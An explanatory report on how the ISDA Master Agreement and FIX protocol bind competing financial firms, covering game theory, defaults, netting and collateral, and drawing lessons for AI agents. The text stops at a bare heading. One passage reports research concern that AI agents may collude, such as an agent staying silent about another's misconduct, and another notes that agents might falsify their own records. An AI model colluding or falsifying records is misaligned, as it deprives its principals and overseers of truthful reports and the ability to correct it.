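# How ISDA and FIX standardized commitments between competing financial firms, and what this suggests for AI agents

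## Why rival firms and AI agents need ways to bind themselves

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, publishes the standard contract for derivatives that two firms negotiate privately. The FIX Trading Community, also a trade association, maintains the FIX protocol, a message standard that investors, brokers and trading venues use to exchange orders and trade reports. Many of the firms that use these standards compete for the same clients but still have to rely on each other's promises, sometimes for decades.

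AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks such as buying goods or negotiating a contract. An agent acts for a principal, the person or company responsible for what the agent does. When two agents deal with each other, their principals may have opposed interests and their developers may be competitors. Each side then has little reason to trust a promise that the other can break without consequence, a problem banks know well. A commitment is a promise that changes what the promisor will do, because breaking it would harm the promisor or is impossible.

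### Swaps, dealers and two sorts of standard

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on a price, a rate or an event. The most common use of a swap, one kind of derivative, is to fix the interest cost of a loan. For example, a company that has borrowed $10 million at a rate that moves with the market might agree to pay a bank a fixed 4 percent a year on $10 million and receive the moving rate in return. If the market rate rises to 5 percent, the company pays $500,000 on its loan and collects a net $100,000 on the swap. If the rate falls to 3 percent, it pays $300,000 on the loan and a net $100,000 on the swap. Its total cost is $400,000 a year in both cases. Rauterberg and Verstein (2013), in *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market*, report that most large firms use swaps to reduce interest-rate risk.

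Exchanges such as the Chicago Board Options Exchange list standardized derivatives. But the company's loan may end on an odd date or shrink by an odd amount each quarter, and a bank will write a swap to match it. A derivative that two parties agree on directly, like this swap, is called an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative.

The bank in the example is a dealer, meaning it stands ready to trade derivatives with many clients and other dealers. Suppose it finds a pension fund that wants the opposite position, and pays the fund a fixed 3.95 percent in exchange for the moving rate. The dealer keeps the difference, $5,000 a year, and changes in rates no longer affect its profit. But it needs both customers to pay, because if the pension fund fails, the dealer still owes the company.

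A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults. An investor who holds $10 million of an airline's bonds might pay a dealer $100,000 a year for protection. If the airline defaults and the bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer owes the investor $6 million. The dealer then has an incentive to argue that the airline has not defaulted.

Most OTC contracts are much alike, even though parties can tailor them. Rauterberg and Verstein attribute this largely to ISDA's Master Agreement, a standing contract whose terms govern every later transaction between the same two parties. At the end of 2011, the OTC market had about 138,000 agreements for posting collateral (cash or securities that secure what one party may owe the other), and 85 percent of them were ISDA forms.

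FIX is an interoperability standard that governs the form and meaning of messages between firms. If an investor's computer sends a broker an order for 1,000 shares, FIX specifies which part of the message holds the quantity and which the price, so that the broker's computer reads the order as the investor meant it. FIX does not by itself oblige firms to do what they agreed to, so two firms can understand each other's messages perfectly and still cheat each other. ISDA's contract, by contrast, sets out what each party owes and what happens if it does not pay.

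### The price of a broken promise

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to cheat. Two firms make a deal in which each must do something costly that the other values. They deal only once, and each can keep its side of the deal (cooperate) or break it (defect). If both cooperate, each gains 3. If only one cooperates, it gains 0 and the other gains 5. If both defect, each gains 1.

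A earns more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B reasons the same way, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Now let the firms sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *d*. Enforcement is imperfect. The payment arrives with probability *p*, which covers everything that can go wrong after a breach: nobody can prove it, the court misreads the contract, the defector has disappeared. If both defect, the claims cancel. Average gains, for A and then B, are:

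| Outcome | No contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | *pd*, 5 − *pd* |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 − *pd*, *pd* |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the other firm cooperates, A does better to cooperate when 3 exceeds 5 − *pd*, that is, when *pd* exceeds 2. If the other firm defects, A does better to cooperate when *pd* exceeds 1. So when *pd* exceeds 2, cooperation is A's better choice whatever the other firm does, which makes it a dominant strategy in game theory terms. The payment *d* must exceed 2 if enforcement is certain, 4 if it works half the time, and 20 if it works one time in ten.

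Under a weak contract, where *pd* is 1.5, a firm does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so in the stable outcomes one firm exploits the other and pays part of the damage. Compensation removes a firm's fear of being the only one to perform, but a fine paid to the state does not. If *d* were such a fine, a firm that expected the other to defect would still get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual defection would remain stable however large the fine.

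The arithmetic holds only if the firms care only about average results and a defector can pay. The second condition is less likely to hold. Raising *d* to 20 to make up for poor enforcement doesn't help against a firm that owns only 3, because the firm can't pay more than it owns.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used a contract of this kind with software agents that learn by trial and error. In their version of the dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other does, and the contract moves 1.5 from a lone defector to the cooperator, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Self-interested agents also have reason to sign, since each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it. But the contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so *p* is 1 by construction and no agent can break the contract, as parties to a real one can. In *Opting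 Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) argues that diamond dealers who had only the courts to rely on would breach often, partly because recovery is uncertain and judgments take a long time.

### Reputation, contract and readable code

Reputation is the oldest way to penalize a breach. A dealer who cheats loses future business. This works best where people deal with each other repeatedly and hear how others have behaved. In Bernstein's account, if a New York diamond dealer ignores an arbitration award for ten working days, the club posts his picture in its rooms and notifies the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. Like the fine in the game, however, a lost reputation hurts the defector without compensating the victim. Reputation also requires a stable identity. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that without robust record-keeping, AI agents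 might erase or falsify their own records.

An enforceable contract adds a third party, a court or an arbitrator, who can order a defector to pay. It can support a deal between strangers who will never meet again, as long as the defector can be found and has something to seize. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party binds itself to perform if the other does too.

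Software can meet that condition more literally. If a program will make one side's decision and the other side can read it beforehand, the other side can check what the program will do instead of waiting for a breach and then trying to recover the money.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the standard theory of such arrangements. In its model, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own program.

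Tennenholtz's solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a one-line program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by switching, and no court is involved. Tennenholtz shows that, for any game, programs of this type can sustain every achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

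The weakness lies in the word "identical". Two developers who both want to cooperate, and who write the rule independently, will almost certainly differ in a variable name or a space. Their programs then defect against each other, and each principal gets 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls the copy-matching equilibrium brittle and examines four sturdier designs:

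- One program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.
- A variant looks for a proof of something weaker, that its own cooperation would imply the other's.
- A "prudent" program also demands proof that the other would defect against a program that always defects.
- A "fair" program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice.

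Two copies of the proof-seeking program cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. That conditional can be proved from the programs' code, so by the theorem the statement is provable too. The fair program avoids an endless loop of simulations more simply, because at every step it has some chance of cooperating without running another simulation.

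Oesterheld proves that any two of the four designs cooperate if their settings meet one condition. Suppose the fair program cooperates outright one time in ten, so it defects against an unconditional defector 90 percent of the time. A prudent program that requires its opponent to defect against such a defector at least 90 percent of the time will cooperate with the fair program. One that requires 95 percent will defect, and the fair program will then cooperate with it only one time in ten. Both developers meant to cooperate, but they chose incompatible settings. This is a reason for developers to share a standard, though that is an inference from the theorem. Oesterheld shows which designs cooperate with each other and does not propose that developers agree on a standard.

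Language models can often predict what a short program will do from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced class names that gave the strategies away, and 84 percent when they had scrambled every name. Newer models would presumably do better. But the agents in these experiments submitted short Python programs that bound them for the game. The conduct of a deployed agent built on a language model comes from a neural network with billions of parameters, and reading the parameters does not reveal what the agent will do.

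*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies partial transparency, where each program receives only some information about its opponent. For example, an agent may be able to send another agent test questions, or may know only that both come from the same model family. In the experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues worry that this cooperation can include collusion, as when an agent that should report another agent's misconduct keeps quiet. A standard that helps agents keep promises to each other will also help them keep promises that their principals or the public would not want kept.

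### Rules that merchants write for themselves

Firms or their associations can write a shared standard themselves, without a legislature, which is called private ordering. Lisa Bernstein wrote the classic studies of it. New York's diamond dealers must sign an agreement to take disputes with fellow club members to the club's arbitrators. Bernstein (2007), in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, describes grain traders whose association adopted its first trade rules in 1902 and gives every member firm, large or small, one vote on changes. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, finds that the cotton trade has almost entirely left the public legal system and that its merchants promptly obey their own tribunals.

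Charny (1996) argues in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order* that private systems of commitment among competitors replace the law in part but also depend on it, because courts remain available and would enforce many of the same contracts. Charny also doubts that common rules appear by themselves. Everyone benefits from the rules no matter who writes them, so no single trader has enough reason to do the work, and large organized interests may shape them in their own favor.

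Rauterberg and Verstein place ISDA in this tradition. They argue that private bodies pervasively regulated the OTC market before the 2008 financial crisis, though many accounts call it unregulated. They concede that private rule-making can go badly wrong, citing LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark that a British bankers' association published and most swaps used. Banks appear to have manipulated it.

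### What the comparison covers

"AI agents from different developers" includes both agents from rival AI laboratories and competing agents that two companies build on the same model. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, such as its memory and tools. The two companies' agents may reason alike, but they belong in the comparison because they serve different principals and have different instructions. The comparison excludes a single company's agents that divide up an internal task, because one principal can give them all orders.

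In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents' need for a common way to communicate from their need for "commitment devices", which enforce agreements and range from escrow payments to legal contracts. This division closely resembles the one between FIX and ISDA, but that comparison is this report's inference. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with internet protocols instead, and they leave open whether a communication protocol might also carry commitments.

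The analogy between AI agents and competing banks needs testing part by part. A bank has a legal identity and assets that a court can seize. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, and Hadfield and Koh observe that the registration systems that would tie an agent to an accountable person or company do not yet exist. In the terms of the game, an agent that nobody can identify has a *p* close to zero, and an agent without assets behind it cannot pay *d*. A principal who takes responsibility for the agent could supply both the identity and the assets, but ISDA-style terms would then bind the principal rather than the agent.

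## How the ISDA Master Agreement binds two parties

IBM and the World Bank made the first modern OTC derivatives trade, a currency swap, in 1981. Other banks soon set up teams to sell swaps, and each bank's lawyers wrote their own template contract. The two sides had to reconcile their templates for every new trade. Market participants called this the "battle of the forms", according to ISDA's fortieth-anniversary history, *Marking a Milestone* (2025). Don Thompson, a former JP Morgan lawyer, remembers it as "a mutual exchange of forms, followed by inaction". Banks traded faster than their lawyers could write contracts, so the backlog grew.

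### From a glossary to a contract

In 1984 a group of bankers met in Florida to discuss the problem. An early attempt to merge the dealers' in-house contracts into one form met so much resistance that it nearly ended the project. The law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore then took over the drafting and began by defining terms, in a document that didn't resemble any dealer's form. Ten dealers founded ISDA in May 1985, and it published the 26-page Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps that year. The code was mainly a set of definitions for dollar interest rate swaps rather than a contract, and a firm could put the terms it chose into its own agreement.

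The 1986 edition added lists of default events and standard representations, the statements of fact that each party makes about itself. ISDA published the first two complete contracts in 1987, one for New York dealers, who wanted a form for dollar interest rate swaps under New York law, and one for London dealers, who also traded swaps between currencies. The London form allowed a choice of English or New York law, and the market soon adopted it as the general framework. Both forms were designed for swaps. Feder (2017) notes in *Market in the Remaking* that even after later additions they comfortably covered only interest rate and currency derivatives.

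The 1992 Master Agreement removed that limit. Two firms could now put every kind of derivative under one contract and, if one failed, offset what it owed on a currency trade against what it was owed on an oil trade. Many firms still held back. At the end of 1995 the Basel Committee, which sets capital standards for banks, recognized that such offsetting could reduce the capital a bank must hold. Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 form, told ISDA that this financial incentive brought in more firms.

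The current version is dated 2002, although ISDA published it in January 2003. Walker (2003), in *Master Class in ISDA*, counts more than 50 substantive changes, compared with a handful between the 1987 and 1992 versions, and traces them partly to the Russian debt crisis, the Malaysian currency crisis and the collapse of the energy company Enron. The form grew from 18 pages to 27 (GlobalCapital, *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple*). It gave parties less time to fix a default, dealt for the first time with performance that becomes impossible, and changed how the parties value trades that end early. Walker, who sat on ISDA's documentation committee, doubted that a small company with a few plain swaps needed all this. The shorter deadlines and the wide discretion in valuing trades help the party that is not in default, and dealers argued that their clients were usually the ones who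 defaulted.

Firms are slow to renegotiate, so contracts on the 1992 form remain in use alongside newer ones. Firms still use the 2002 form for new relationships. For example, the power company Meridian Energy used it for an agreement dated May 2024.

ISDA's agreement is often estimated to govern more than 90 percent of OTC trades, but exact figures on its use are old. ISDA's share of collateral agreements was 85 percent as of 2011, and that figure excludes firms that trade without collateral. Newer figures describe the association's size rather than the contract's market share. ISDA had nearly 90 members in 1987 and now has more than 1,000, in 76 countries. In a 2010 judgment on Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, a court called the form "probably the most important standard market agreement used in the financial world".

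### One swap and its documents

On 31 May 2019 the London branch of Natixis, a French bank, signed an interest rate swap agreement with Precise Mortgage Funding 2019-1B, an English company that was issuing notes to investors. They used ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002), a preprinted text of 14 sections. They left its wording unchanged and put all their changes in the Schedule, a separate document in five parts. ISDA supplies the forms but is not a party to such contracts.

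The Master Agreement and Schedule do not by themselves commit anyone to a trade. Each trade has its own Confirmation, which records the economic terms. For the company in the introduction that swapped a moving rate for a fixed one, the Confirmation would list the $10 million on which the parties calculate interest, the 4 percent rate, the benchmark for the moving rate and the payment dates. Under section 9(e), the parties are bound from the moment they agree on terms, even by telephone, so the Confirmation may only be evidence of a promise they have already made.

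Before the 2008 crisis, dealers often had many live trades not yet confirmed in writing. As Feder explains, some legal systems require a written contract for a derivatives trade, so a missing Confirmation could leave a firm with an unenforceable claim just when its counterparty failed. It could also hide that the two sides had understood the trade differently. Regulators now generally give financial firms one or two business days to confirm trades that do not go through a clearing house. Many firms use electronic platforms that confirm a trade only if the versions entered by the two sides match. In the third quarter of 2015, firms confirmed about 99 percent of credit derivatives this way, 92 percent of interest rate derivatives and 40 percent of equity derivatives.

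A Confirmation can be short because it borrows terms from ISDA's definitions booklets. At the time of the Natixis swap, the booklet for interest rate trades was the 2006 ISDA Definitions, which ISDA has since replaced with a 2021 edition. These booklets define details that affect how much a party owes, such as how many days count as a year. At 4 percent a year on $10 million, the company owes $101,111 for a 91-day quarter if the parties count a year as 360 days, and $99,726 if they count it as 365. Each method has a defined term, so the parties can choose one in a few words.

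The last document is the credit support annex, which covers collateral. It sets out how to calculate a party's exposure (what it would lose if the other failed), how much exposure either side will accept before it can ask for collateral, and which assets qualify. Under ISDA's English-law annex, the recipient takes ownership of the collateral and must later return equivalent assets. Under the New York annex, it normally receives only a security interest, a right to take the assets if the other side defaults. Natixis and Precise attached an annex and tied its collateral requirements to credit ratings.

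Section 1(b) ranks these documents in case they contradict each other. The Schedule prevails over the preprinted form, and a Confirmation prevails over both, but only for its own trade. Feder reports that firms are wary of broad language in Confirmations because a trader's paperwork could override a term that the firm's lawyers negotiated for the whole relationship.

The Natixis Schedule shows how much the parties can choose:

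| Matter | Preprinted form | Natixis and Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Right to terminate if the other party defaults on its loans | Applies only if selected | Does not apply |
| Right to terminate if a merger weakens the other party's credit | Applies only if selected | Does not apply |
| Automatic termination on bankruptcy | Applies only if selected | Does not apply |
| Additional termination events | Parties may write their own | Four, including early repayment of the notes |
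| Currency of the closing payment | Euro under English law, dollars under New York law, unless the parties name another | Sterling |
| Governing law | Parties name it in the Schedule | English law |
| Courts | English courts, in some cases alongside others | English courts only |

Most parties choose English or New York law, and the form contains jurisdiction terms for both. If they choose New York law, they accept the jurisdiction of the state's courts and the federal court in Manhattan. Natixis and Precise chose English law but deleted the standard clause on courts and wrote their own.

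Clack and McGonagle (2019) note in *Smart Derivatives Contracts* that parties may alter any provision through the Schedule, though ISDA does not intend them to amend the printed text directly. Because parties start from the same printed text, a lawyer who knows it can go straight to the Schedule to find the changes that apply to the whole relationship. Walker complained that some companies skipped this check and signed whatever their bank sent them, often without reading it.

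### Why all the trades form one agreement

In Section 1(c), the parties declare that the Master Agreement and all Confirmations form one agreement, and that they would not otherwise have entered into any of the trades. The clause is meant to protect each party if the other goes bankrupt.

When a company fails, a liquidator (in American law, a bankruptcy trustee) takes over its affairs and tries to raise money for its creditors. In many countries the liquidator may continue the failed company's profitable contracts and reject the unprofitable ones. Derivatives traders fear this practice, which they call cherry-picking.

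Suppose a bank has two swaps with a firm that has just failed. The first is worth $6 million to the firm, and the second is worth $5 million to the bank. If the swaps are separate contracts, the liquidator keeps the first, and the bank must keep making payments worth $6 million. The liquidator rejects the second, leaving the bank with an unsecured claim for $5 million. If unsecured creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, the bank gets $2 million, so the two swaps together cost it $4 million.

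If both swaps belong to one agreement, the liquidator must accept or reject the whole agreement. The bank then owes the $1 million difference. The failed firm's other creditors are $3 million worse off than under cherry-picking, so the clause shifts a loss from the bank to them.

Those creditors never signed the agreement, and two parties cannot change bankruptcy law by contract. Feder therefore adds that the clause works only if the law governing the failed firm recognizes it. In Japan in the early 1990s, lawyers working with ISDA had to persuade the government that such offsetting was enforceable, and the necessary legal reform took years. Precise and Natixis had less use for the clause, because their Schedule limited the agreement to one swap.

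### Defaults, blameless events and time to cure

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player either cooperates or defects. A real firm can pay a day late because of a computer fault, or pay on time while it is sliding into bankruptcy. Much of the Master Agreement is therefore a list of what counts as a default and how long a party has to put it right. The 2002 form has eight events of default:

| Event of default | What triggers it | Time to cure |
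|---|---|---|
| Failure to pay or deliver | A party misses a payment or delivery under the agreement | One local business day after notice |
| Breach or repudiation | A party breaks another obligation, or denies that the contract is valid | 30 days after notice for most breaches, none for repudiation |
| Credit support default | A party or its guarantor fails to perform under a collateral or guarantee document, or the document lapses | Any period in that document for a failure to perform, otherwise none |
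| Misrepresentation | A party's statement of fact proves materially incorrect or misleading | None |
| Default under specified transaction | A party defaults on a separate financial trade with the same counterparty | That trade's own period, or one local business day for a final payment if it has none |
| Cross-default (optional) | A party defaults on borrowed money above an agreed threshold | Any period in the loan for a missed payment |
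| Bankruptcy | A party becomes insolvent or enters insolvency proceedings | 15 days to have a creditor's petition dismissed, none in most other cases |
| Merger without assumption | A party merges, and the new company does not take on its obligations | None |

Under the 1992 form, a party had three business days to make a late payment and 30 days to get rid of a bankruptcy petition. Even with the shorter payment period, a missed payment can take days to become an event of default. In an example from ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019), a bank misses a payment on Monday and its counterparty sends notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a public holiday and does not count, so the bank has Thursday to pay. If it doesn't, the event of default occurs on Friday.

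Several events occur outside the agreement. In another of ISDA's examples, two banks set the cross-default threshold at $10 million. One of them then fails to repay loans of $6 million and $5 million from other lenders. Together the loans exceed the threshold, so the other bank may terminate their swaps even though it has received every payment due on them. In effect, a bad reputation with other lenders has a contractual consequence. But Walker points out that the clause covers only borrowed money, so a firm that defaults on a derivative with an unrelated third party does not, in general, give its other counterparties the right to terminate.

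Termination events cover trouble for which neither party is strictly at fault. A new law may forbid a payment, a disaster may prevent it, or a tax change may make it more expensive. A merger that leaves a party much less creditworthy also counts, if the parties have selected that option. They can also add their own events, commonly a fall in a party's credit rating. The 2002 form has a waiting period of up to three business days for an illegal payment and up to eight for an impossible one, in case the obstacle disappears. After a termination event, usually only the affected trades can be ended, whereas a default allows the other party to end all the trades.

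Neither kind of event normally ends the trades automatically. The party with the right to terminate must give notice, and it may prefer not to if the trades have moved in the defaulter's favor, because closing them out would require it to pay the defaulter a large sum. Under section 2(a)(iii), the non-defaulting party may instead suspend its own payments while the default lasts, a right that has led to litigation.

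### A promise the promisor had no power to make

Each party also makes statements about itself, which section 3 of the form lists:

- It exists as a legal entity, has the power to sign and perform the agreement, and has taken the steps needed to authorize this.
- The agreement breaks no law, court order or other contract that applies to it, and it has all the official consents it needs.
- Its obligations are valid, binding and enforceable.
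- It is not in default, and no lawsuit threatens the agreement or its ability to perform.
- The information that it has supplied, where the Schedule identifies it for this purpose, is accurate, and so are its statements about tax.
- If the parties select this option, it is acting as principal and not as anyone's agent.

The parties automatically repeat nearly all of these statements each time they make a new trade. A false statement is generally an event of default, unless it is about tax. This protection works well against a party that has lied about a lawsuit, but it fails if the false statement is about the party's power to contract. Banks in London learned this in 1991, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham*.

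Many English local authorities entered into interest rate swaps in the 1980s. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham made nearly 600, on sums totalling about £6 billion, although its actual debt was about £390 million. Most of them were bets on interest rates and did not hedge any loan. The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare them unlawful.

An English council has only the powers that statute gives it. No statute mentioned swaps, so the banks relied on a general power to do things that help a council carry out its functions, or are incidental to them. They argued that borrowing was one of these functions and that swaps helped a council manage its debt. Parliament had regulated council borrowing in detail, and the judges held that swapping interest payments was not incidental to it. Their ruling covered all local authorities and included swaps that hedged a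 real loan.

The banks' contracts were therefore void. A bank could not demand future payments or rely on a council's statement that it had the power to sign, because that statement was part of the same void contract. In later cases courts made parties return money they had received under such swaps, but this unwound the deals instead of enforcing them. In the introduction's game, the probability *p* of collecting compensation was zero, whatever amount *d* the contract specified.

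A standard form cannot give a party the legal capacity to contract, so evidence of that capacity has to come from outside the form. Under their Schedule, Natixis and Precise each had to prove that their signatories had authority to sign. Precise also had to deliver a copy of a legal opinion confirming its capacity to enter into the agreement.

The closest equivalent for AI agents is an agent making a deal its principal never authorized. Neither *Hazell* nor ISDA's form addresses that case, so this is an inference. The parallel is also imperfect, because courts sometimes hold a principal to an unauthorized deal if the principal led the other side to believe the agent had authority. But an agent's own assurance that it may sign has the same weakness as the councils' assurances, so the other side needs proof from the principal.

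## What happens when a party defaults: netting and collateral

When a party to a valid agreement defaults, the other party can end all the trades between them and replace them with one sum that one side owes the other. Lawyers call this close-out netting. It limits what a firm can lose when its counterparty fails, and collateral can reduce the loss further. Both protections depend on bankruptcy law.

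### From default to a single sum

Suppose a bank, B, has several swaps with a firm, A, and A defaults. ISDA breaks the close-out into seven steps:

1. The event of default occurs, after any time to cure has run out. If A puts things right before B acts, B loses its right to terminate.
2. B sends a notice naming an early termination date, at most 20 days ahead. B cannot withdraw the notice.
3. Once the notice takes effect, neither side has to make further payments on the trades.
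4. The trades end on the named date.
5. B works out what each trade was worth, includes any payments that were already overdue, converts everything into one currency and adds it up.
6. B sends A a statement of the total and of who owes it.
7. The payment is due the same day. After a termination event, it is due two business days later.

Parties that have selected automatic termination on bankruptcy don't need to send a termination notice. They tend to choose this where local insolvency law might block a notice sent after proceedings begin.

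The net sum may be in A's favor, in which case B must pay it even though A defaulted. The 1992 form let parties agree instead that a defaulter would get nothing, however much its trades were worth. The 2002 form dropped that option.

### Putting a value on the trades

A swap is worth roughly what it would cost to replace. The company in the introduction pays a fixed 4 percent on $10 million. If its bank fails with three years left, and other banks now charge 5 percent for the same swap, replacing it will cost the company an extra $100,000 a year. That adds up to $300,000 over three years, but money due later is worth less today, so the old swap was worth a little under $300,000 to the company.

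The 1992 agreement offered two ways to reach such a figure. Under Market Quotation, the party valuing the trade asks four leading dealers for the price of a replacement, discards the highest and lowest quotes, and averages the other two. If the quotes are $280,000, $290,000, $300,000 and $350,000, the trade is worth $295,000. With three quotes, the party takes the middle one. With fewer than three, it has to use the other method, Loss, and make its own reasonable, good-faith estimate of what the termination costs it.

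The defaulter can check a figure based on dealers' quotes, but dealers may refuse to quote in a crisis, when firms are most likely to need them. The Loss method always produces a figure, but the party that calculates it stands to gain from it. The 2002 agreement replaced both methods with the "close-out amount", the cost or gain of replacing the trades or obtaining their economic equivalent. The non-defaulting party may use dealers' quotes, market data or its own models, as long as its procedures and the result are commercially reasonable. The defaulter can challenge the result in court, but only after the other party has set it.

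### What netting saves, and who pays for it

Suppose firm A becomes insolvent when it owes firm B 100 on one swap and B owes A 60 on another. A's unsecured creditors recover 40 percent of what they are owed. If A had paid in full, B would have received 100 and paid 60, leaving it with 40.

| | B receives | B pays | B ends up with | Loss against full performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full performance | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
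| No netting | 40 percent of 100 = 40 | 60 | −20 | 60 |
| Netting | 40 percent of 40 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Netting, and B holds collateral of 30 | 30 + 40 percent of 10 = 34 | 0 | 34 | 6 |

Suppose A defaults when it owes B 100 and B owes it 60. Without netting, B must pay the 60 in full and claim the 100 alongside A's other creditors. With netting, B keeps the 60 as payment toward the 100, so only the remaining 40 is at risk. If B also holds 30 in collateral from A, the amount at risk falls to 10.

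Netting also spares B from paying in full while it waits for what it is owed. In ISDA's example of four trades, a bank without netting might have to pay $7 million immediately, then wait months or years for some fraction of the $9 million it is owed. With netting, the bank pays nothing and has a claim for $2 million.

A's other creditors bear the cost, as they do with the ban on cherry-picking. Netting and collateral together save B 54 and leave A's estate with 54 less.

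Netting greatly reduces exposure across the whole market. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) reports that the world's OTC derivatives had a gross market value of $22.8 trillion at the end of 2025. This is the total replacement value of every contract, with none offset against another. Legally enforceable netting reduced the exposure by about 85 percent, to $3.4 trillion, before counting any collateral. The report draws on data that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, collects from derivatives dealers. The $845 trillion often cited for this market is the notional amount, the sum on which parties calculate payments, like the company's $10 million, and most of it never changes hands.

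### Two kinds of margin and one shared model

Derivatives traders call collateral "margin." Variation margin covers what one party would owe if the trades ended today. If the swaps move $200,000 in B's favor, A gives B $200,000, and if they move back, B returns it. Large firms usually settle variation margin every day.

But if A fails, B needs several days to end the trades and replace them, and prices may move against it in the meantime. Initial margin covers losses from those price moves. Both sides post it at the outset, usually with an independent custodian, so that neither loses its own margin if the other fails. At the end of 2025, the leading firms in ISDA's survey held $1.0 trillion of variation margin and $525 billion of initial margin on trades outside clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it to both.

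Parties can disagree about variation margin because they may value a swap differently. They can disagree even more about initial margin because it depends on a forecast. If each firm used its own model, they could disagree every day without either having made a mistake. Firms therefore began using ISDA's Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM) in 2016. It is designed to calculate enough margin to cover the loss over a ten-day period in 99 percent of cases.

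Each firm first calculates its sensitivities, meaning how much its trades gain or lose when a market price or rate moves by a small amount. It multiplies each one by a risk weight that ISDA publishes, which reflects how far that price or rate might move. It then combines the results using published correlations, because losses on one trade often come with gains on another. For two risks with weighted sensitivities *a* and *b* and correlation *r*, the core formula is:

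margin = √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)

For example, B's trades might lose $10,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that two-year interest rates rise, and gain $8,000 for every hundredth that ten-year rates rise. If both risk weights are 60, *a* is −$600,000 and *b* is $480,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin is $360,000. If A used its own model with a correlation of 0.5, it would get about $550,000 for the same trades, and neither firm could prove the other wrong. (These weights and correlations are invented, and the full model covers many more risks.)

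Two firms using SIMM can still get different answers, because each calculates its sensitivities with its own pricing software. If A puts the ten-year sensitivity at $7,000 instead of $8,000, it calculates a margin of about $365,000. But the firms can now trace their disagreement to that one number and check it.

Collateral requires less from the defaulter than the rest of the contract does. B does not have to find A, sue it or know what else it owns. In the introduction's game, a deposit of slightly more than 2, certain to reach the victim of a breach, would make cooperation the dominant strategy. A principal could post such a deposit for an AI agent that has no assets of its own. This is an inference from how margin works, not a claim ISDA makes. The two sides would still need someone to hold the deposit and a way to establish a breach.

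### Why netting needs a statute

Bankruptcy law normally treats similar creditors alike, but netting lets one of them recover more than the others. ISDA lists three ways a country's insolvency law may interfere with netting. It may restrict offsetting against an insolvent firm, bar enforcement of a termination clause triggered by the insolvency, or let the liquidator enforce only the contracts that favor the insolvent firm and reject the rest.

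Legislatures have to remove these obstacles. The United States did so through "safe harbors", which exempt derivatives from ordinary bankruptcy rules. Roe (2011), in *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator*, identifies six:

| Matter | Ordinary creditor | Derivatives counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting debts and selling collateral | Must stop when the firm files for bankruptcy | May go ahead at once |
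| Payments and collateral received in the last 90 days | Often has to return them | May keep them |
| Offsetting debts against each other | Limited without court permission | Broad right |
| Assets the firm sold for less than they were worth | Has to give them back | Mostly exempt |
| Ending a contract because of the bankruptcy | Generally not allowed | May choose |
| The bankrupt firm's right to keep or reject a contract | Has to accept the firm's choice | Exempt |

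ISDA also publishes a Model Netting Act, a draft statute that governments can adapt. It makes close-out netting enforceable against an insolvent party and bars cherry-picking. India passed a netting statute in 2020, and China recognized close-out netting in a 2022 law on futures and derivatives.

A statute may still leave doubts about a particular kind of counterparty, such as an insurer or a city. ISDA therefore commissions legal opinions for its members, country by country, on whether courts would enforce its netting terms. A bank that trades with a German company needs an opinion that the terms would hold under German law if the company became insolvent. ISDA warns that the opinions need updating as laws change.

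These opinions affect business long before anyone defaults. B's credit department can treat its exposure to A as 40 only if it has a good opinion. Otherwise it has to assume 100, and B may have to hold more capital if it is a regulated bank.

### Lehman Brothers

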